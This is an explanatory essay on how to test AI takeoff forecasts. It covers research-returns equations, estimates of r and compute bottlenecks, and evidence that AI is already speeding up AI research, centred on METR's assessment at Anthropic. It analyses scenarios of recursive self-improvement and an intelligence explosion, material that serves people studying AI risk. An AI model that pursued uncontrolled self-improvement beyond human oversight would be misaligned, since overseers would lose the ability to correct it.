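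The modeller also has to decide in advance what counts as an input. Climate models aren't meant to predict emissions, so it is fair to correct their forecasts for errors in emissions. Cotra likewise took the efficiency of algorithms as given. A takeoff model, however, is meant to explain the growth of software efficiency, so correcting for an error in that growth would remove the result that was supposed to test the model. It is fairer to correct for spending and chip supply, at least until AI itself starts to affect them much.

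### From short-run accuracy to long-run accuracy

The pace multiplier is a limited test of takeoff because it assumes that reality follows the scenario's path, only faster or slower. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories. In one, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027, and in the other it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate forecasts for the normal years are weak evidence for the sudden change, because people who expect no takeoff could have made them too.

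The newsletter had claimed that the two sides' predictions do not diverge until AI is very powerful. Lifland replied that there will be plenty of evidence before then, though interpreting it will take care and people may ignore it. The newsletter's author agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the text to say the predictions do not diverge "much" before then. The practical question is how much short-run results should change the view of someone who starts out unsure.

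Suppose a reader gives a takeoff model a 30% chance of being roughly right. If it is right, she thinks its forecasts for the next year have an 80% chance of doing well. If it is wrong, they still have a 60% chance, because they mostly continue existing trends. As with milestones, bad results should change her probability more than good results. Good results should raise it only from 30% to 36%, while bad results should lower it to 18%.

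Short-run results are more useful for dates. A mistake about the current pace usually shifts every later date, and the error grows with distance. If progress continues at 65% of the expected speed, an event forecast for two years away arrives about one year late, and one forecast for ten years away arrives more than five years late. Long before anyone could test Cotra's assumption about the brain, someone who tracked the efficiency of algorithms after 2020 could have moved her date much earlier.

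The best direct evidence on whether short-run forecasting skill lasts comes from a 25-year study by Tetlock and his colleagues. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage even in the short run, so short-run results were some guide to long-run accuracy on the same subject. This gives a reason to trust people who have forecast AI capabilities well when they forecast capabilities further ahead, but much less reason to trust them about takeoff. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project itself guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

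## Testing the assumptions inside a takeoff model

Researchers can already measure some of the quantities that determine a takeoff model's predictions, although nobody has yet seen AI do most of AI research. Many of these models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology.

### The takeoff equation

Let A stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Let R stand for research input, which at its simplest is the number of researchers. The equation is

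growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to have more research going on at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research input rises.

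When humans do the research, A can grow at a constant rate only if the company keeps hiring, so that R^λ rises as fast as A^β. A then grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the returns parameter r. When r is 1.2, each doubling of research input produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose AI does all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the simplest assumption is that R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

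After five doublings, A is 32 times its starting value. If β = 1, the growth rate has by then doubled for λ = 1.2 (32^0.2 = 2) and halved for λ = 0.8 (32^(−0.2) = 1/2). The next table shows how long the doublings take in each case if the first takes about 4 months.

| Doublings of A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 81 months | 40 months | 23 months |
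| 20 | 34 years | 80 months | 29 months |

A 20% error in r is therefore enough to change the model's prediction from a takeoff within two and a half years to a gradual slowdown. The difference also takes time to appear. After five doublings the two extremes are only a year apart, and by then AI is already doing all the research.

With r = 1.2, the equation implies that A becomes infinite after about 31 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose instead that every generation of AI takes a month to build and test. The first brings one doubling of efficiency, and each later one brings 20% more doublings than the one before. After a year, there have been about 40 doublings, compared with 12 if every generation brought one. A grows faster than exponentially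 but is still finite on every date. A forecaster can therefore drop the prediction that A becomes infinite and still predict a very fast takeoff.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews this method and its problems. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that uses the paper's estimate, reports it as an r of around 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers. It concludes that software efficiency probably grew faster, which would put r above 1.

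People disagree about both numbers in this division. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. Estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from twofold to threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects these estimates, and the table shows the r that each combination gives.

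| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research input doubles each year | r if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 |

Some of these combinations are more credible than others, because the lowest growth figure describes small models and companies care about large ones. But even the middle rows include values above and below 1.

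Eth and Davidson probably overestimate r by counting only people as research input. AI research also uses computing power for experiments, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose research staff double each year, chips for research grow as fast as the world's stock, and staff and chips get equal weight. Research input then grows about 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, counting the chips lowers r from 1.58 to 1.16.

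The method also assumes that efficiency has grown at a roughly constant rate. If progress was speeding up during the years studied, the ratio of the two growth rates no longer equals λ/β. The assumption was a reasonable approximation before AI helped much with research, but it becomes less accurate as AI helps more, which is also when the answer becomes more important.

Evidence from outside AI does not narrow the range much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, many of them for whole countries, in which the exponent on research input runs from 0.10 to 0.85. The estimates of how existing knowledge affects new discoveries imply a β between −0.44 and 0.98, where a negative β means that discoveries make later ones easier. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho cite two surveys of this literature. One found that returns diminish only weakly as knowledge accumulates, and the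 other found that they diminish fairly strongly as more people do research at once.

Data from a period of steady growth can reveal only the ratio r = λ/β. The separate values don't matter if AI researchers duplicate each other's work as much as humans do. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4, so an r of 1.25 requires a β of 0.32. Suppose these values are right for humans, but copies of one AI system tend to have the same ideas, so their λ is only 0.1. Improvements would still get harder at the same rate, so β would stay at 0.32 and r would fall to about 0.3.

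The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks something like this is likely. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he points out that Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, which is a λ of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, a λ of about 1.4. Naam reads the experiments with large teams of AI agents as showing that adding agents speeds up work on many separate problems but helps much less with a single hard one. If λ were 0.1 for research, doubling the output would take 1,024 times as many agents.

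One of his figures comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Fitting a power law to these numbers gives an exponent of almost exactly 0.1. However, experiments need chips as well as ideas, and OpenAI might have had plenty of useful experiments but lacked the computing power to run them. In that case, the figure would be weak evidence about duplicated work.

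### When computing power limits research

To represent this limit, economists combine two kinds of research input in a **constant-elasticity production function**:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and E is the computing power available for experiments. Both equal 1 today, so R is also 1. The number a is the weight of computing power, and σ is the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A σ of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1, the formula above is undefined, and economists use its limiting form, R = E^a × L^(1−a).

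If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and R approaches a^(1/ρ) × E. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and this limit is twice E. A company with a billion AI researchers could then do at most twice as much effective research as today, until it got more chips. The next table gives the increase in R for other values, with equal weights and no extra computing power.

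| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The limit also depends on the weight given to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If computing power gets the other two-thirds of the weight, the limit at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

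If research input R reaches a limit and stops rising with A, the feedback loop ends. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β), so progress slows whatever r was before. An r above 1 therefore leads to lasting acceleration only if computing power does not become the bottleneck first.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It used changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' pay. If a company buys far more computing power per researcher when computing power gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. In the paper's baseline model, they were strong substitutes, which would allow a takeoff driven by software alone. An alternative model accounted for the increasing computing power needed each year for experiments on the largest AI models. It gave a σ of about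 zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without more chips.

An invented example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by tripling the computing power per researcher. That gives a σ of log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. But suppose the computing power used in a frontier experiment also triples. Each experiment then costs 1.5 times as much relative to a researcher's pay, but each researcher still runs the same number of them, so σ is zero.

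Choosing between the two models requires knowing whether small experiments are a good guide to how large AI models will behave. The price data can't settle that, and Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research computing power and wages. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the results inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for running experiments. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Judging by the table, doubling is probably too small a change to be very informative about σ. Twice the labour increases progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46%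 if it is 2, and few managers could guess their own progress that precisely. Ten times the labour multiplies progress by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2. A company could run this larger test by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents and the same share of chips.

Computing power might also matter because many software improvements work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. They suggest this may be too pessimistic, because companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for improvements that work at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, companies might have looked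 for different improvements.

The supply of chips can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which better AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where 1 is the point at which it can sustain itself, and the economic loop adds 0.4. Together they exceed 1, so growth accelerates even though the software loop alone would fade out. The economic loop is probably slower because it requires new factories and power stations. A forecaster who finds that r is below 1 for the software loop has therefore ruled out a fast takeoff driven by software alone, but perhaps not slower kinds.

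### Measuring the whole loop

The simplest version of the takeoff equation assumes that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that companies could in principle measure. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and derive the condition

r × (effect of AI capability on research input) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

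They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the last factor is 4.5 / ln 2, or about 6.5. The product is then above 1 if each extra point on the index raises research input by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

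To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, while the evidence from early 2025 showed no clear gain. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, or a little over half of what the condition requires. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers' work is only part of research input.

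A loop this weak could still matter a lot. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength s eventually makes software efficiency grow 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback. This loop's strength is about 0.56, so efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful. If the first eight points brought no productivity gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the true figure has probably been rising and that their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's July 2026 note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

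They also suggest estimating the same quantity by multiplying the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI by an exponent that measures how much that work improves as AI gets better. In older data, the exponent is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the gain reached 15% per point. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The exponent comes from combining two separate studies of earlier AI models, so this method gives only a rough idea of how much the loop could strengthen.

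Naam (2026) is more sceptical, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used above, compared with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those numbers replace the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which is close to Naam's estimate. So the choice of which workers' reports to believe could be enough to explain a difference of about this size. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

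The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays, summarised the wider argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. On Naam's side, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a positive β, but most people who expect a takeoff also accept that β is positive and think λ is larger, so AI researchers multiply faster than the difficulty grows.

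Smith gives two replies from people who expect more. METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which suggests that the loop is already fairly strong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as quickly as it did at mathematics, because computers can check many of the results in both fields. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. Patel is predicting the loop's future strength, while Naam's factor describes its strength today, so both could be right. But with equal weights and no extra chips, 50 times as much labour would make research input only 16 times as large if σ is 2, and less than twice as large if σ is 0.5.

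Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training uses two processes, each taking half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Someone observing it midway might conclude that a takeoff had begun.

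They add that the acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at optimising software, where computers can check the results, without improving nearly as fast at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Software efficiency would then satisfy the condition for takeoff even though AI's effect on the economy did not accelerate. A forecaster who uses the equation to predict when superintelligence will arrive is assuming that the acceleration will not be narrow.

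### Finding the assumptions that change the answer

In a **sensitivity analysis**, a modeller varies the inputs over their plausible ranges and checks whether the conclusion changes. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation has few enough inputs for a reader to do this by hand. They assume software efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their table, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

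This result shows that the claim "the loop is currently too weak" depends on a single number, which different researchers put at 3, 3.5 and 10. It doesn't show that acceleration has begun. The tenfold estimate, published in 2026, has to be paired with the growth of research input in the same years, including the extra computing power that companies now use to run AI. If research input had also grown tenfold a year, r would be back at 1.

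The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision of its model is a larger example. The biggest part of the five-year delay came from a smaller research speed-up before automation, so early speed-up is a good thing to measure first. Ranking assumptions this way can mislead, because the effect of one often depends on the others. If σ is 0.5, research input soon reaches its ceiling, and changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 makes little difference. If σ is 2, the same change determines whether there is a takeoff at all. A modeller who varied r only with σ at 0.5 would wrongly conclude that r was unimportant.

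Modellers avoid this by varying all the inputs together. In a **Monte Carlo simulation**, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. Davidson and Houlden (2025) do this for a takeoff driven by software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They give each input a log-uniform distribution, so every doubling within its range is equally likely. For one input, they assume that after AI automates AI research, software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

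The output depends on the parameter ranges as well as the equations. If a modeller draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 4, about 60% of the runs will have an r above 1. With a range from 0.2 to 2, only 30% will. The simulation's "probability of acceleration" therefore largely reflects the modeller's opinion about r. It is still useful, because other people can see that opinion and replace it with their own. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and say they put little faith in its specific numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, the author who replied to comments agreed that the uncertainty about the limits of software was much larger than the simulation had allowed for.

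### When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement among models adds little support for a result if the models share an estimate that may be wrong, just as agreement among forecasters adds little if they have all read the same study. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by modellers, that a result is robust because several models produce it.

Models in this field often share estimates, and models that build on each other are likely to repeat the same mistakes. *GATE* takes its r of 1.25 for software from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's study, so the two should count as one estimate. Tom Davidson co-wrote both Forethought analyses and the paper on economic feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues extended that paper's framework.

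METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has only a few inputs, can show whether the larger model's forecasts depend on its extra detail. If the two models give similar dates, objections to that detail matter less, and readers can check the simpler model more easily. If the dates differ, the modellers can add the missing parts to the simpler model one at a time to find which one is responsible. Agreement between the models is not evidence for any assumption METR kept from the original, such as that research done by AI will follow the same equation as research done by humans.

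Models provide better evidence when they differ on the assumption that people doubt. Ord's analysis drops the assumption that the loop can turn ever faster without limit. The date on which AI becomes infinitely capable then disappears, but faster-than-exponential growth remains possible, which makes that growth the more robust result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead separates AI that does its existing research tasks more efficiently from AI that takes over tasks only humans could do before. It treats the tasks as complements, so the ones left to humans can hold up the rest. But it deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't resolve the concern that σ is close to zero.

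Estimates of r from different kinds of data would be more convincing than further models. If growth rates from the past decade, an AI company's spending records and a randomised experiment with AI agents all gave an r of about 1.3, a single mistake could hardly explain all three. Nearly every estimate so far comes from past growth rates, and AI companies have not published the spending records needed for the second kind of estimate.

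## Measuring whether AI already speeds up AI research

In most models of a fast takeoff, AI speeds up AI research well before it takes the research over. The speed-up starts small, while people still do most of the work, and grows as the systems improve. Researchers can look for this early stage now. Measuring it is the most direct test of a takeoff model available before a takeoff, because research speed-up is one of the quantities in the model's equations. Testing a model against benchmark scores or economic growth requires further assumptions.

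As with other milestones, we would learn more from finding no speed-up than from finding a moderate one, because people who expect a slow takeoff also expect better tools to help researchers.

### Separating AI's help from everything else that grew

Nobody can observe how a company's research would have gone without AI. Comparing this year's research with an earlier year's doesn't isolate AI's effect, because AI companies have also hired more people, bought more chips and spent more money in the meantime.

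Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Suppose a company's pace has doubled. We can't tell from the pace alone whether AI contributed. AI might have multiplied the company's research labour by 3.5 while its R&D compute stayed the same, which would double the pace because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Or the company might have doubled both its human staff and its R&D compute, with no contribution from AI.

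However, a company needs more staff and chips every year just to keep its pace constant, so growth in these inputs does not always explain an acceleration. To explain one without crediting AI, a sceptic has to show that the inputs grew faster than usual, or that researchers made a discovery that would have helped them anyway. Reasoning models, which drove the acceleration that Epoch AI found, were such a discovery.

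### What randomised trials can show

Random assignment removes the problem because it makes the groups with and without AI alike, on average, in everything else. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how METR did this in the spring of 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of them an hour or two long. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and compared the time they took with their estimates.

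In the trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but believed it had made them 20% more productive. They already knew their projects very well and used tools that are now long out of date, so we can't use the slowdown to estimate AI's effect on AI research in late 2026. But their misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on self-reports.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, but only very weak evidence of its size. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Developers who expect to lose hours by working without AI have more reason to refuse at the lower rate, and if they do, the trial will underestimate the benefit. Timing had also become unreliable, because some developers ran several AI agents at once.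 If someone starts three agents on three tasks and reads her email while they work, it isn't obvious how long each task took her.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the speed of short programming tasks. A researcher who writes her code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run the experiment, or may test an idea that was not worth testing. Measuring a whole company's speed-up would require an experiment that assigns AI to entire research teams and follows them for months, and no AI company has published one.

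### Staff estimates, merged code and automation indices

Without such experiments, companies ask their employees how much more productive AI makes them. The answers at Anthropic have risen steeply. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites a median of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

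The 12-fold figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since people put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain does not equal the company's. Correcting for the overconfidence in the 2025 trial, where developers overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.4, would only lower the figure from 12 to 8 or 9.

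The difference between speeding up a person and speeding up a company matters more. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, she works about 1.8 times as fast overall. In Greenblatt's model, even a 12-fold increase in all research labour would make software progress only 3.9 times as fast without extra chips.

Better surveys have problems too. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) objected that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. In *Featured Research*, METR says it also has reasons to doubt the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in its own survey of 349 technical workers.

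Output is easier to judge accurately than productivity, but the outputs companies can count often aren't the ones that matter. In mid-2026, for example, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code don't account for quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa reasoned that researchers would not produce so much code unless it was useful for the rest of their work. Suppose research output equals (code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s), where s is coding's share of the job. If coding is half the job and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about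 2.8, times the output. If coding is a third of the job, output doubles.

Kwa says that others at METR disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's post described a possible problem. When code became easier to produce, the commenter's team could test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. Code that people write because it takes very little effort may also have very little value.

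Anthropic also publishes an automation index, in which its own models rate how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and is close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

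An index of this kind measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also assists with tasks that people lead, or smaller if much of what Claude leads is work that nobody would otherwise have done. Such extra work is also a problem for another method in METR's *Notes*, which used 5,305 transcripts of METR's staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on their productivity gains. Adding up how long a person would have needed for each task gives too high a figure if the person would have skipped some of the tasks.

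### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure AI's effect on research across a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

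METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of how efficient Anthropic's training methods were, and figures on staff, training compute and spending on AI agents. It also saw records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR held about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring acceleration also met with METR often. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

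The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

That interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the acceleration may be real.

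The result also depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. A few weeks earlier, the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these (Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report) finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise stayed the same.

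Including internal models is reasonable because they are the ones the company's researchers use, but mixing release dates with training dates can create a false acceleration. Suppose a company makes steady progress and always releases its models three months after training them. If an analyst dates the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training, she will count 15 months of progress in the last 12 and find an acceleration of 1.25. The earlier figure of 1.7 suggests that such effects could not explain all of METR's result.

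After seeing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

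The judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another AI can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. There is independent evidence that this difference matters. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

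An error in the other direction is also possible. METR lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

A doubled AECI slope may also mean that software progress more than doubled. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not accelerated. Suppose compute and better software had each supplied half of the earlier progress. For total progress to double while compute's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution would have had to triple. This is one reason METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely before it began its analysis.

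### How much of the acceleration to credit to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It considered the number substantially uncertain and thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The published evidence supports the guess only indirectly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though the surveys include the Slack polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

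AI's share of the increase implies a research speed-up. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI's speed-up is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That matches the figure Lifland and colleagues take from the study. The next table shows how the result changes across METR's range and when AI's share is only half.

| Total acceleration | AI's speed-up if it caused 80% | AI's speed-up if it caused 50% |
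|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

These are slight underestimates, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. The top row would hardly surprise someone who expects AI to be an ordinary productivity tool. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Tadepalli argues that less than half of the speed-up should be credited directly to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. METR excluded an acceleration in training compute, but R&D compute is different. Suppose AI multiplied research labour by 1.7, and Anthropic's R&D compute grew 2.4 times as much as needed to keep the old pace. In Greenblatt's model, the first change multiplies progress by 1.34 and the second by 1.48, together doubling it.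 AI's direct contribution is then a little over 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they could be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the chips. Someone asking whether better AI leads to faster research, given how companies behave, should therefore count both effects, but predicting whether a legal limit on R&D compute would slow the company down requires separating them. Tadepalli is interested in such limits, which would work better the smaller AI's direct share of the speedup is.

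METR searched for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or computing power for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as new details arrived. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may have avoided a shortage of computing power for experiments by buying more of it, so the lack of a shortage would not show that AI researchers can do without it.

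### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that outsiders cannot weigh the evidence themselves and have to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

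The public can examine and debate the report's AECI slope, as Tadepalli and others have done. The claim about bottlenecks matters most for what happens next, but they have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

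Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

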